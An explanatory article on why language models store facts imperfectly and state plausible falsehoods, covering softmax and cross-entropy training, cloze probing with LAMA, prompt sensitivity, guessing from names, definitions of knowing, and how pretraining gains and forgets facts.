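# Why language models store facts imperfectly and state plausible falsehoods

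## What it means for a language model to store a fact

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to words, given the other words around them. Although nobody enters facts into it by hand, a model trained on enough text can complete sentences about capitals, birthplaces and record labels, often correctly and without a document or search engine. Its wrong answers are usually as fluent as its right ones. Since 2019 researchers have been trying to find out where models store this information and why they fail this way.

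In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) had BERT-large, which Google had released the year before, complete the sentence "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___". Its top two completions were Rome and Florence, each with a log probability of -1.8, or a probability of about 0.17. Naples followed at 0.15, Milan at 0.09 and Bologna at 0.08. The correct answer is Florence. The output doesn't show which answer is remembered and which is invented, because the same computation over the same set of numbers produced both.

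The model's probabilities were less even for other sentences. For "Adolphe Adam died in ___", it gave about 0.61 to Paris, the correct answer, and 0.03 to the runner-up, London. For the developer of the JDK, a programming toolkit, its top five answers were IBM, Intel, Microsoft, HP and Nokia. The expected answer, Oracle, was not among them, but all five are technology companies. Petroni and colleagues found that BERT-large's wrong answers tend to be of the correct type.

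Researchers usually write such facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Conti, born in, Florence). A cloze prompt is a sentence with a blank in place of the object.

### From text to probabilities

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens. What the model does with them depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. BERT-large has 340 million parameters. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained the model on 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of those, and adjusted the parameters so that the model got better at restoring the originals from the words on both sides. Most large models since then have learned by predicting the next word from only the words before it. Both kinds of model output a score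 for every token in the vocabulary.

A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token $v$ has score $z_v$, its probability is

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. An exponential is always positive, so every token gets some probability, however small, and the total is always 1. The formula has no setting for "no answer".

Training usually measures error with cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually appears in the text. Suppose a training sentence has Florence in the blank. A model that gave Florence a probability of 0.17 has a loss of 1.8, and one that gave it 0.61 has a loss of 0.5. The training program calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats this on the next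 batch of text.

A false sentence in the training text changes the parameters in the same way a true one does, because the training loss does not depend on truth. When the model cannot tell two contexts apart, it gets the lowest average loss by giving each continuation a probability proportional to how often it follows them. This may be all that happened with Conti, since a model whose parameters held nothing about him except that his name looks Italian could produce much the same list of cities.

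BERT-large is tiny by present standards. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a 7-billion-parameter version trained on about 6 trillion tokens. That is roughly twenty times BERT-large's parameters and well over a thousand times its training text, but both models use softmax and are trained with cross-entropy loss.

Developers now rarely stop after next-word training. A model with only this training is called a base model, and it continues whatever text it gets. Further training to follow requests turns it into an instruction-tuned model, the kind people chat with. Some developers release both, as the Allen Institute did for each size of its earlier OLMo 2, according to *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026). Researchers can compare the two to see what the later training changed.

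### Inside the transformer

Nearly all of these models are transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the standard architecture for large language models. A forward pass is one run of the model from input to output. The model first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers (1,024 in BERT-large). The vectors then go through a stack of layers (24 in BERT-large). A hidden state is the vector at one position after one layer.

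Each layer does two things to a hidden state $h$, and both are additions:

$$h' = h + \text{Attention}(\text{all visible positions}), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h' + \text{MLP}(h')$$

In the attention step, several attention heads work in parallel, 16 per layer in BERT-large. Each head computes a weight for every position it can read, mixes information from those positions according to the weights, and adds the result at the current position. Information moves between positions only through heads, so nothing about "Conti" can affect the blank at the end of the sentence unless a head moves it there.

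The MLP (multilayer perceptron) step works on one position at a time. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, passes the result through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common interpretation of this arithmetic, in which each unit in the middle responds to some pattern in the hidden state, and the more strongly it responds, the more of its own fixed vector it adds to the output. This looks rather like a memory with keys and values, which is one reason MLP layers are a main candidate for where a model stores facts.

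Each layer adds to the hidden state rather than replacing it, so the state at any point is the sum of the original token vector and everything the attention heads and MLP layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. A layer's output stays available to all later layers unless some component cancels it.

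A final matrix converts the last hidden state into the scores that go into softmax. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, the score for Florence is therefore also a sum, with one term from each head, one from each MLP layer and one from the starting vector. A model with BERT-large's dimensions has about 400 such terms. The score for Rome is another sum over the same components. The model gives Florence a higher probability than Rome if Florence's total is higher, and the network doesn't need to store Conti's birthplace in any single place.

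### Records and predictions

A database, by contrast, either holds the triple or does not, and a query returns a record or nothing. *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Yates and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difference with Alan Turing, who never married. The public database Wikidata records this explicitly by listing "no value" for his spouse. GPT-3, then one of the largest language models, continued "Alan Turing married" with "Sara Lavington" with 21% probability, and "Alan Turing and his wife" with "Sara Turing", his mother's name. It also named Sally Ride, an astronaut who never went to the moon, as the first woman there.

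Databases fail too, but more often by omission. Wikidata listed only the French citizenship of the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who is also a US citizen. GPT-3 gave France a probability of 67%, Canada 26% and the United States very little, so it largely missed his US citizenship and wrongly suggested a Canadian one. Researchers cannot print a list of what a model contains, as they can with a database. They have to query it and look at the probabilities.

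Instruction-tuned models can and do write "I don't know", so the claim in *The Life Cycle of Knowledge in Big Language Models*, a 2023 survey, that a language model will always guess, whatever the question, is too strong for them. But "I don't know" is made of tokens like any other answer. It has to be more probable than Rome or Florence, and softmax includes no separate check on whether a record exists.

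A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its trained parameters alone. Closed-book questions test this knowledge by supplying no documents. The term comes from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) by Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer. An experiment in *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) confirms that parametric knowledge comes from the training text and not from general skill with language. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on ordinary text scored 40.3% on LAMA, Petroni and colleagues' set of cloze prompts, while its counterpart trained on anonymised text scored 3.8%.

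A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn. Some studies count every wrong answer as a hallucination, so rates from different studies may not be comparable.

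### Four reasons for a wrong answer

An accuracy score shows that an answer was wrong, but not why. The training text may never have contained the fact, or it may have contained the fact but training did not store it in the model's parameters. The fact may be stored, but the question fails to elicit it. Or the model may have assigned the correct answer a substantial probability but given a different answer.

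The training data for most models are secret, so nobody outside the company can check whether a fact was in them. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) avoided this problem by using nanochat, a family of small models whose 97 million training documents are public. They searched the documents for the answers to two standard sets of questions. Where they found no passage giving the answer, a 1.9-billion-parameter model was right 0.8% of the time on one set and 1.5% on the other. A model can rarely state a fact that was missing from its training text, at least when the answer is hard to guess.

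Even when the documents contained the answer, the best model got only about a quarter of the questions right. Accuracy was more than twice as high for answers found in more than fifty documents as for answers found in one to five, so repetition helps. It is harder to tell how many of the remaining failures are facts the model never stored, because failing to retrieve a stored fact produces the same wrong answer. The smallest models, with 561 million parameters, scored under 1% by exact match, and Gu and colleagues suggest that they lack the capacity to memorise. The evidence for this is weak, because the same models scored only 2 to 3% even with the answering passage in the prompt. They may simply be bad at answering questions.

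An experimenter has to ask about the same fact in several ways to tell whether a model lacks it or fails to recall it. A model may correctly state that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and then fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built around such cases and reports that failures of recall outnumber missing facts in the strongest models tested. Missing facts call for more data or a larger model, but fixing failures of recall requires changing how the model uses what it already stores.

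*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a right answer losing to a competitor. The right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, and its possible first tokens together had about half the probability: 0.24 for "Saint", 0.12 for "St", 0.13 for "C" and a little for others. The token "Mos", which began a different answer, had 0.31, so a program that always outputs the most likely token picks "Mos". Across nine instruction-tuned models, the first tokens of the right answer had a probability of at least 0.2 in between 16 and 47% of wrong answers.

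Those percentages are high estimates, because in about four fifths of these cases the model output a correct first token and then completed the answer wrongly, as when it wrote "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith." The probability it assigned to "Adam" may have had nothing to do with Smith. The remaining cases, where the model output a wrong first token, make up only 3 to 10% of the wrong answers.

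It is unclear which of the four reasons explains the answer "Rome". Florence scored equally high, which suggests that the model had stored the fact but just failed to produce it. But the model could have ranked Florence highly only because the person's name looked Italian, in which case even the right answer would have been a good guess. Petroni and colleagues themselves warn that BERT may answer correctly because certain words often occur together.

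### What counts as knowing

Whether BERT-large "knows" where Conti was born also depends on the definition. Petroni and colleagues say a model knows a fact if it predicts the missing object in a cloze (fill-in-the-blank) sentence. BERT-large fails this test because it ranks Rome first and the correct city second, although the two scores are equal when rounded. It would pass if the test counted the top two predictions.

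Rewording a prompt can also change a model's answer. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, point out that a model may put Berlin after "The capital of Germany is" and Hamburg after "The city which is the capital of Germany is called". They examined five philosophical definitions of knowledge and tested some of them on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model affirmed that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs, and that mammals do not lay eggs. It does not know that platypuses are mammals under a definition that requires consistency with everything that follows from a belief, but it does under a pragmatic definition, which requires only that the belief mostly lead to correct predictions. In their survey, 54% of philosophers denied that present models know anything and 11% affirmed it, while computer scientists split almost evenly, 31% to 34%. *Beyond Questions* (2026)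 reports that the field still has no agreed practical definition of knowledge.

Experimenters therefore choose a definition and state it. Calderon and colleagues use two, one for encoding a fact and one for knowing it. A model encodes a fact if more than half of its gradable responses are correct in at least one of two tasks that reproduce the original context. It knows the fact only if it passes the same threshold on each of four questions, two phrasings in each direction. The definitions deliberately allow a model to encode a fact without knowing it.

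In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measure knowledge of a fact by degree instead of as a yes or no. They pair each correct answer with each plausible wrong one and take the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. Of the five cities printed for Conti, the correct answer, Florence, scores higher than Naples, Milan and Bologna and ties with Rome, so the fraction is three out of four, or 0.75.

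The score in this definition can come from a probe instead of the output probability. A probe here is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's hidden states, in this case whether an answer is correct. (The LAMA probe is a set of test sentences.) On the same questions and the same three models, the classifier measured on average 40% more knowledge than the best measure based on output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Google's Gemma and 14% for Meta's Llama.

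## Testing for facts with fill-in-the-blank sentences

Between 2019 and 2021, researchers usually tested what a language model knew by giving it a sentence with a blank to fill in. Most of these studies used LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), the set of cloze prompts that includes the sentence about Conti. The models are now obsolete, but the arguments over what a LAMA score means also apply to later tests.

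### How LAMA works

Petroni and colleagues took their facts from four sources. Google-RE supplied 5,527 facts about where and when people were born and where they died. T-REx supplied 34,039 facts from Wikidata in 41 relations, such as "capital of", "native language" and "shares border with", with at most 1,000 facts per relation. ConceptNet, a database of common sense, supplied 11,458 facts in 16 relations, such as the fact that ravens can fly. The last 305 came from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, which the researchers rewrote by hand as statements. For example, "Who developed the theory of relativity?" became "The theory of relativity was developed by ___".

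"Language Models as Knowledge Bases?" used one template for each relation in Google-RE and T-REx, such as "[S] was born in [O]", with the subject filled in and the object left blank. It included only facts whose object is a single token, because a model can build a longer answer in several ways and the choice between them would have affected the score. Each of the six models tested ranked the same set of about 21,000 tokens, shared by all six vocabularies, because choosing from fewer tokens is easier.

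The score is precision at one. A fact counts as 1 if the expected object ranks first and as 0 otherwise, and the scores are averages within each relation and then across relations. Where a relation allows several right answers, the scoring program first removed the other known ones from the ranking. BERT-large did best of the six models. Its scores, in per cent, were:

| Facts | BERT-large | Always the commonest object | Extraction system with oracle |
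|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | 10.5 | 4.4 | 7.6 |
| T-REx, all | 32.3 | 22.0 | 33.8 |
| T-REx, one-to-one | 74.5 | 1.8 | 10.0 |
| T-REx, many-to-one | 34.2 | 23.9 | 33.8 |
| T-REx, many-to-many | 24.3 | 22.0 | 36.7 |
| ConceptNet | 19.2 | 4.8 | – |
| SQuAD | 17.4 | – | – |

The extraction system in the last column turns sentences into triples. Petroni and colleagues gave it sentences that state the tested facts, and an "oracle" that matched its output to the right subject and object. Without the oracle, it scored 6.1% on T-REx. BERT-large came within two points of the assisted system without being given those sentences. Petroni and colleagues suggested that language models might one day replace databases extracted from text.

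On many-to-many relations, BERT-large scored only about two points higher than a program that always answers with the most common object. The high score of 74.5% comes from just two relations, "capital" and "capital of", with 937 facts between them.

Even when BERT-large's first answer was wrong, the right one often ranked high. The right answer was among the model's top ten for about 60% of the T-REx facts, and among its top hundred for about 80%. LAMA counted some answers as wrong only because they were plural or spelled differently. For example, BERT-large gave the English bulldog as a subclass of "dogs" rather than "dog", and an Australian politician's party as "Labour" rather than "Labor", the Australian spelling.

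Petroni and colleagues called their scores a lower bound on the knowledge stored in the models. They had found that other templates sometimes worked better, so a model might store a fact but fail to produce it only because of the wording. They compared this to a database that stores a relation as "works-for" and returns nothing to a user who asks for "is-working-for".

But a score is a lower bound only if the right answers come from stored facts. One of their own results gave some reason to doubt that they do, because BERT-large did better on facts whose object appeared often in its training text, but not on facts whose subject did. We would expect this from a model that favours common answers. A model that had learned about particular people and places should have done better on those that appeared more often in its training text.

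### Facts that one wording misses

BERT completed "DirectX is developed by ___" with Intel. When Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) changed the prompt to "___ released the DirectX" in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, BERT correctly ranked Microsoft first. To find alternative prompts, they searched Wikipedia for sentences containing both the subject and the object of a known fact, and kept the words connecting them. They also paraphrased existing prompts by translating them into German and back. They then tested up to 40 candidates for each relation on a separate set of facts.

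The best single prompt for each relation raised BERT-large's T-REx score from 32.3% to 39.4%, and a weighted combination of prompts raised it to 43.9%. Changing "plays in" to "plays at" in the template for sports positions added 23 points. For religion, "x who converted to y" scored 60 points higher than "x is affiliated with the y religion". At least one candidate prompt produced the right answer for 56% of the facts.

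A prompt doesn't have to be English. *AutoPrompt* (2020) describes a program that puts five or seven arbitrary tokens between the subject and the blank and swaps them one at a time. The program estimates which replacement would make the right objects more probable, using the same kind of calculation as training. Its prompt for sports positions was "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive ___". With such prompts, the score of BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, rose from 31.1% to 43.3%, and the paper concluded that BERT contains more factual knowledge than earlier estimates suggested.

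Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, measured how much a model's answers vary with the wording of the template. Their collection, ParaRel, has 328 templates for 38 relations, or about 8.6 per relation. Consistency is the share of template pairs that get the same answer from the model, right or wrong, so a fact with $n$ templates gives $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons. They measured it on the 31 relations with only one right answer per subject. They also restricted the model's answers to objects that occur in the relation, so it could not fill a blank for a television network with "tv".

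Even with this help, BERT-large gave matching answers for only 61.1% of the pairs. It gave the birthplace of Adriaan Pauw, a Dutch statesman, as Amsterdam when the template was "was born in", Madagascar when it was "is native to", and Luxembourg when it was "is a ___-born person". It got 48.1% of the facts right with LAMA's original template, 65.7% with at least one template, and 29.5% with all of them. For about 36% of the facts, the answer was right in some wordings and wrong in others.

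It is hard to say which of these figures measures knowledge. Elazar and colleagues took the 65.7% as evidence that the models do not store a large part of T-REx, since even eight or nine attempts failed on the rest. But a guesser choosing from a short list of candidates is more likely to find the right answer in several attempts. Guessing can also raise the strict figure if the guess is always the same. A program that always gives the most common object gets 23.1% of the facts right with every template, so BERT-large's 29.5% is not much better.

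Elazar and colleagues also tried to train the inconsistency away. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities $P$ is from another, $Q$:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

They added this divergence, taken in both directions for every pair of templates, to the usual training loss, so that BERT-base was penalized when it gave different probabilities for two wordings of the same fact. After training on three relations, its consistency on 25 others rose from 58.2 to 64.0%, and the share of facts it got right in every wording rose from 27.3 to 33.2%. When they left out the usual loss, consistency reached 80.8%, mostly because the model gave the same wrong answers across wordings, and accuracy fell to 16.9%.

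Sensitivity to wording may be largely a weakness of older models, since Calderon and colleagues found that phrasing had no significant effect on 13 newer ones.

### Right answers without the fact

*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) examined BERT-base's answers about the native languages of five French-speaking actors. The model answered French for Jean Marais, Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, Albanian for Orane Demazis, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane. These look like guesses from the names. Such guesses score well on the LAMA benchmark because most people with Italian-sounding names do speak Italian.

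To see how much of the score came from names, Poerner and colleagues removed questions in which a name hinted at the answer. They first deleted every fact whose subject contains the answer, such as "Fiat Multipla is produced by Fiat". This removed 12% of the facts overall and 81% of those about manufacturers. For relations such as birthplace, nationality and native language, they then tested BERT on each part of the person's name, with prompts like "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___". If the right answer was among BERT's top three predictions, they deleted the fact.

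On the facts that remained, BERT-large's score fell from 30.6 to 23.0% and BERT-base's from 29.2 to 20.2%. BERT might have been guessing from names, or the remaining facts might have been more obscure. Poerner and colleagues also tested a version of BERT-base in which a vector computed from Wikipedia replaced the subject's name, so that the model could not use the spelling. Its score fell only from 29.1 to 28.2%. The remaining facts were about as easy for a model without access to the names, so guessing from names probably explains most of BERT's loss.

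The template can suggest an answer even when the subject is missing. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) hid both the subject and the object, as in "___ was born in ___", and compared BERT-large's predictions with those it made when only the object was hidden. In more than half of the relations, the two sets of predictions had a correlation above 0.6.

Cao and colleagues then built a second test, WIKI-UNI, with the same 41 relations but every answer equally common within a relation. The five most common answers to a relation cover an average of 48% of its questions in LAMA and 8% in WIKI-UNI. BERT-large's answers changed little in how concentrated they were, as the five it gave most often made up 58% of its predictions on LAMA and 52% on WIKI-UNI. Its precision fell from 30.4% to 16.5%. The researchers concluded that the model was mostly making guided guesses.

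That conclusion is too strong. WIKI-UNI contains more questions with rare answers, which BERT had fewer chances to learn, so some of the lost points may reflect facts it never stored. BERT's 16.5% is also far more than the 1.7% that a program would get by always giving the most common answer. Jiang and colleagues found something similar on LAMA when they averaged over the different answers to each relation, so that a common answer counted no more than a rare one. The score for always giving the most common answer fell from 22.0% to 2.2%, but BERT-large's fell only from 32.3% to 25.7%. BERT-large was clearly doing more than repeating common answers, although it could still have been using clues in the names.

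Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, inserted "not" into the templates and found that BERT-large often gave the same answer. It completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly", at probabilities of about 0.61 and 0.74. Its top answer stayed the same for 45% of the facts in many-to-one relations and 54% of those in many-to-many relations. Exceptions included "Lexus is not owned by ___", which it completed with "Ferrari".

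So BERT-large could associate birds with flying without distinguishing the true statement from the false one. Kassner and Schütze also trained a BERT-base from scratch on an artificial text with as many negative sentences as positive ones. It memorised about 90% of the sentences it had seen but got only 20% of new ones right. After further training on labelled true and false sentences, it classified new ones perfectly. The architecture can evidently handle negation, but the model did not learn to do so by filling in blanks.

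In another test, Kassner and Schütze put a misleading word in front of the sentence. BERT-large correctly answered that Anatoly Alexine was born in Moscow, and ranked Kiev second. Given "Kiev? Anatoly Alexine was born in the city of ___", it chose Kiev with a probability close to 1. They used only questions that BERT-large had answered correctly, so its score without the extra word was 100%. In many-to-one relations, a random word lowered the score by 22 points, an answer to a different question about the same relation lowered it by 48, and one of the wrong answers that BERT-large had ranked highest lowered it by 60. When twenty neutral sentences separated such a wrong answer from the question, the score still fell by 41 points.

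The loss varied a great deal between relations. Adding one of BERT-large's most likely wrong answers to the sentence lowered its score by 30 points on the one-to-one relations, which are the two about capitals, but by 99.5 points on the birthplaces in Google-RE. LAMA gives equal credit for a correct birthplace and a correct capital, although the added word made the model get nearly all of those birthplaces wrong and left most of the capitals correct.

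The layout of a prompt can affect a model's accuracy. In *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (Petroni, Lewis and colleagues, 2020), BERT-large received each question with a passage about a different subject, which contained a plausible wrong answer. Accuracy fell by 12.4 points when the passage ran straight into the question, but by only 0.5 points when BERT's separator token stood between them. BERT was trained partly to judge whether two pieces of text belong together, which may have helped it ignore the irrelevant passage.

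In some of the same experiments, BERT-large could read the Wikipedia text that accompanies each fact. This text often contains the answer, but the model still scored only 62.6% on T-REx. Some of its failures on LAMA therefore probably have causes other than missing knowledge. The model may not recognise what kind of answer the template calls for, or it may give a reasonable answer that differs from the expected one.

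### Prompts that learn the answers

Guessing also complicates the results of the prompt searches. Jiang and colleagues and *AutoPrompt* both chose their prompts using training facts, up to about 1,000 for each relation. None of these facts were in LAMA, so they seemed unable to give away the test answers. Dante's birthplace, for example, should not reveal John Donne's.

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, showed that the training facts reveal quite a lot. They first improved the search with OptiPrompt, a method that replaces the words of the prompt with vectors and adjusts them directly, without requiring them to match any token in the vocabulary. This raised BERT-base's score to 48.6%. They then checked how much of that score came from BERT.

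First they left BERT out altogether. A program that always gives the commonest answer in the training facts scored 17.3% on LAMA. A simple classifier called Naive Bayes, which also uses the words in the subject's name, scored 24.6%. For a subject $s$ made up of the words $w_1, \dots, w_n$ and a relation $r$, it chooses the object $o$ with the highest value of

$$P(o \mid r)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(o \mid w_i)$$

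where both kinds of probability come from counts in the training facts. It had apparently learned, for instance, that anything with "football" in its name is probably a member of FIFA, and it got 60% of the "member of" questions right.

They also ran OptiPrompt on a network with BERT-base's structure but random numbers for parameters. Such a network stores no facts, yet it scored 19.9% on a slightly reduced version of LAMA, against 50.8% for the trained model. The information had to come from the prompts, which training had mostly tuned to produce the most common answer. For religion, always giving the most common answer was enough to score 53.7%. Much of the 60-point gain that Jiang and colleagues reported for that relation could have arisen the same way.

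AutoPrompt got no correct answers from the random network, but its prompts for the trained BERT also had the fault of favoring common answers. The program could not use proper nouns or any of the training answers in its prompts, yet for six relations it found prompts that produced the most common answer more than 95% of the time. Its prompt for the position a person held, "Explorers voting municipal → consecrated ___", produced "bishop" every time. Ordinary rewording can have this effect too. Adding "a" to "has the position of ___" raised the share of "bishop" answers from 9.5% to 50.9%, although only 27.3% of the people in the test were bishops.

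To separate the two effects, Zhong and colleagues divided LAMA into easy and hard facts. A fact is easy if a model can predict it from the training facts alone. They used three models to decide this: the Naive Bayes classifier, a BERT with all its parameters randomised and then trained on those facts, and a BERT with only its token vectors randomised before the same training. This gave 10,546 easy facts and 23,493 hard ones. BERT-base's scores, in per cent, were:

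| Prompts | Hard facts | Easy facts | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA's hand-written templates | 24.3 | 41.5 | 31.1 |
| Jiang and colleagues, best single prompt | 25.6 | 47.0 | 34.1 |
| *AutoPrompt* | 26.7 | 68.2 | 42.2 |
| OptiPrompt | 33.0 | 75.6 | 48.6 |

AutoPrompt beats the hand-written templates by 27 points on the easy facts but only 2.4 on the hard ones, so its advantage came mainly from exploiting patterns in the answers. OptiPrompt still gains almost nine points on the hard facts, which is decent evidence that hand-written templates miss facts that BERT stores. But Zhong and colleagues point out that a better classifier might have predicted some of the hard facts too, so this isn't proof.

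The optimised prompts also led BERT to make new mistakes. Antarctica is the right answer to 72% of LAMA's questions about continents, and BERT placed Snowdon, the highest mountain in Wales, in Antarctica when given the prompts from either AutoPrompt or OptiPrompt. With the hand-written template, BERT answered "Wales", which LAMA counts as wrong because the listed answer is "Europe".

The best single estimate of how much BERT-base had stored is probably its 24.3% score on the hard facts with the hand-written templates. Nobody had tuned those templates on answers, and the simple models could not predict those facts. But undetected clues in the names may make the score too high, and awkward templates may make it too low. Nobody has shown that these errors cancel out, so a LAMA score is not really a lower bound.

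Results also depend on which facts are tested, and many tests asked mainly about well-known subjects. Veseli, Singhania and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion*, drew a random sample of more than 3.9 million facts from Wikidata and found that biases in earlier benchmarks had led researchers to systematically overestimate the models. Safavi and Koutra (2021), in *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models*, reviewed the research up to then and found broad disagreement about what the models had acquired. Some studies concluded that training on text alone may give a model knowledge like a database's, while others concluded that the result was not precise or robust enough. Safavi and Koutra attributed this partly to each study setting its own standard for what a model should know, and noted that researchers had not agreed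 on which clues a test may contain.

### From blanks to questions

Kassner and Schütze had pointed out a more basic problem with LAMA, that it gives a model no way to decline to answer. They looked for a probability below which they could dismiss an answer as a guess, but no single threshold worked for all the prompts. Instruction-tuned models made a different kind of test possible because they can produce free-form answers, including "I don't know."

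The best-known tests of this kind are SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, and SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 of its questions that Google researchers published in 2025. Each question has one short answer, often a name, date or number. A second language model compares the response with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Because answers can be longer than one token and there is no list of candidates, a lucky guess is much less likely than on LAMA, though a model can still sometimes guess a plausible nationality or decade from a name.

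Like LAMA, these tests normally use a single wording and one direction for each fact, so a wrong answer could still mean either that the model lacks the fact or that it failed to recall it. Declining to answer is also ambiguous, because the model may lack the fact or may have learned to decline questions of that kind.

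## How training writes a fact into the parameters

Experimenters can narrow down why a model gets a closed-book question wrong by controlling which facts appear in its training data, how often, and in what words. Many invent the facts to be sure the model has not already been trained on them.

### What one sentence does

Suppose a model reads "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in Florence" during training, and gives Florence a probability of 0.17 at the point where the word appears. The effect of each token's score on the loss $L$ has a simple form:

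$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v} = p(v) - y_v$$

where $y_v$ is 1 for the token that appears in the text and 0 for every other token. So the sentence pushes Florence's score up with a strength of 0.83 and pushes Rome's down with a strength of 0.17.

The scores are not parameters, however. The training program has to work backwards from them through the layers, a calculation called backpropagation. In the simplest version of training, it then changes each parameter $\theta$ by

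$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ is a small number such as 0.0002. The model is now slightly more likely to put Florence after these words.

Training on the next batch of text changes the same parameters to reduce the loss on that batch, and nothing in the formula preserves what the model has learned about Conti's birthplace. Some of these later changes happen to lower Florence's score again.

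### Invented facts in a real training run

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues measured both the gain and the loss in OLMo, an earlier family of open models from the Allen Institute. The institute had published checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and the exact order of the training text, so the researchers could resume training where it had stopped and add their own material.

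Researchers had GPT-4 write 120 encyclopedia-style passages about things that don't exist, such as the Zorgon-Calidus government of Mars. They trained a separate model once on 40 of the passages, ten times on another 40 in identical words, and ten times on the last 40 in different words, with 100 training steps between repetitions. Each step is one update on about 4 million tokens. They then continued training on ordinary text for another 1,500 steps.

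Each passage came with 15 test sentences. Five were copied from the passage, five were paraphrases of those, and five required combining several of its statements. Chang and colleagues recorded the log probability of each sentence's correct ending after every training step. Each time the model trained on the passage, this probability soon jumped and then fell. The jump was largest for the copied sentences, smaller for the paraphrases and smallest for the combinations. When the researchers reworded the passage between exposures, the gap between copied sentences and paraphrases almost disappeared.

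The model with 7 billion parameters gained more per exposure than the one with 1 billion. However, a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than one trained on 170 billion. Chang and colleagues therefore suggest that larger training sets help mainly because they present more facts often enough to be learned, rather than because the model learns faster.

To describe forgetting, they took the fraction $R$ of the total gain that remained $t$ steps after the last peak. It fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of $t$:

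$$R(t_2) - R(t_1) \approx -a\,\log_{10}\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

For sentences copied from the repeated passages, $a$ was 0.25 at the middle checkpoint, so the model lost about a quarter of the gain between steps 10 and 100 and another quarter between steps 100 and 1,000. Chang and colleagues call this a power law, but this line reaches zero, which a power law only approaches.

If the line is extended, it reaches zero after about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps. The researchers infer that this is a "learnability threshold". If a fact's appearances are further apart than this, its gains never accumulate, however long training lasts. This would explain why models do badly on long-tail facts, which appear rarely in the training data. But the researchers followed the forgetting for only about 1,500 steps, so the threshold lies more than ten times beyond their data. They also measured only probabilities,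 not when a model starts to state the fact.

Repeating a passage word for word produced larger jumps than rewording it, but also somewhat faster forgetting, and the two groups ended up at a similar level. Chang and colleagues think this partly explains why removing duplicate documents improves models. The evidence for that is thin, because at the last checkpoint the model forgot paraphrased test sentences at the same rate in both groups ($a$ = 0.21), and it forgot combinations more slowly when the passage had been repeated word for word (0.16 against 0.19).

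Batch size made a clearer difference. With batches one sixteenth as large, $a$ rose from 0.25 to 0.31, and the estimated point of complete forgetting came after 2.8 billion tokens instead of 105 billion. Most of this 37-fold drop came from each step covering a sixteenth as much text, and the number of steps fell only from about 25,000 to 11,000. Still, a fact recurs after a certain amount of text whatever the batch size, so large batches do give rare facts a better chance of recurring before they are forgotten.

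A simplified example shows why frequency matters so much. Suppose each sighting of a fact adds 1 to the memory, and a fraction $r$ of the memory survives until the next sighting. Just after the $n$th sighting, the memory is

$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots + r^{n-1} = \frac{1 - r^n}{1 - r}$$

which approaches $1/(1-r)$ as $n$ grows. For $r = 0.9$ the memory settles at 10. For $r = 0.1$ it settles at 1.1, which it reaches at the second sighting, so further training at the same frequency adds almost nothing.

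Both values could describe the same fact, with sightings 22 times as far apart in the second case, since $0.9^{22}$ is about 0.1. If we treat the memory as a gain in natural log probability, a gain of 10 multiplies the probability by about 22,000 and a gain of 1.1 multiplies it by 3. An answer that started at one in a million would rise to about 2% in the first case and three in a million in the second.

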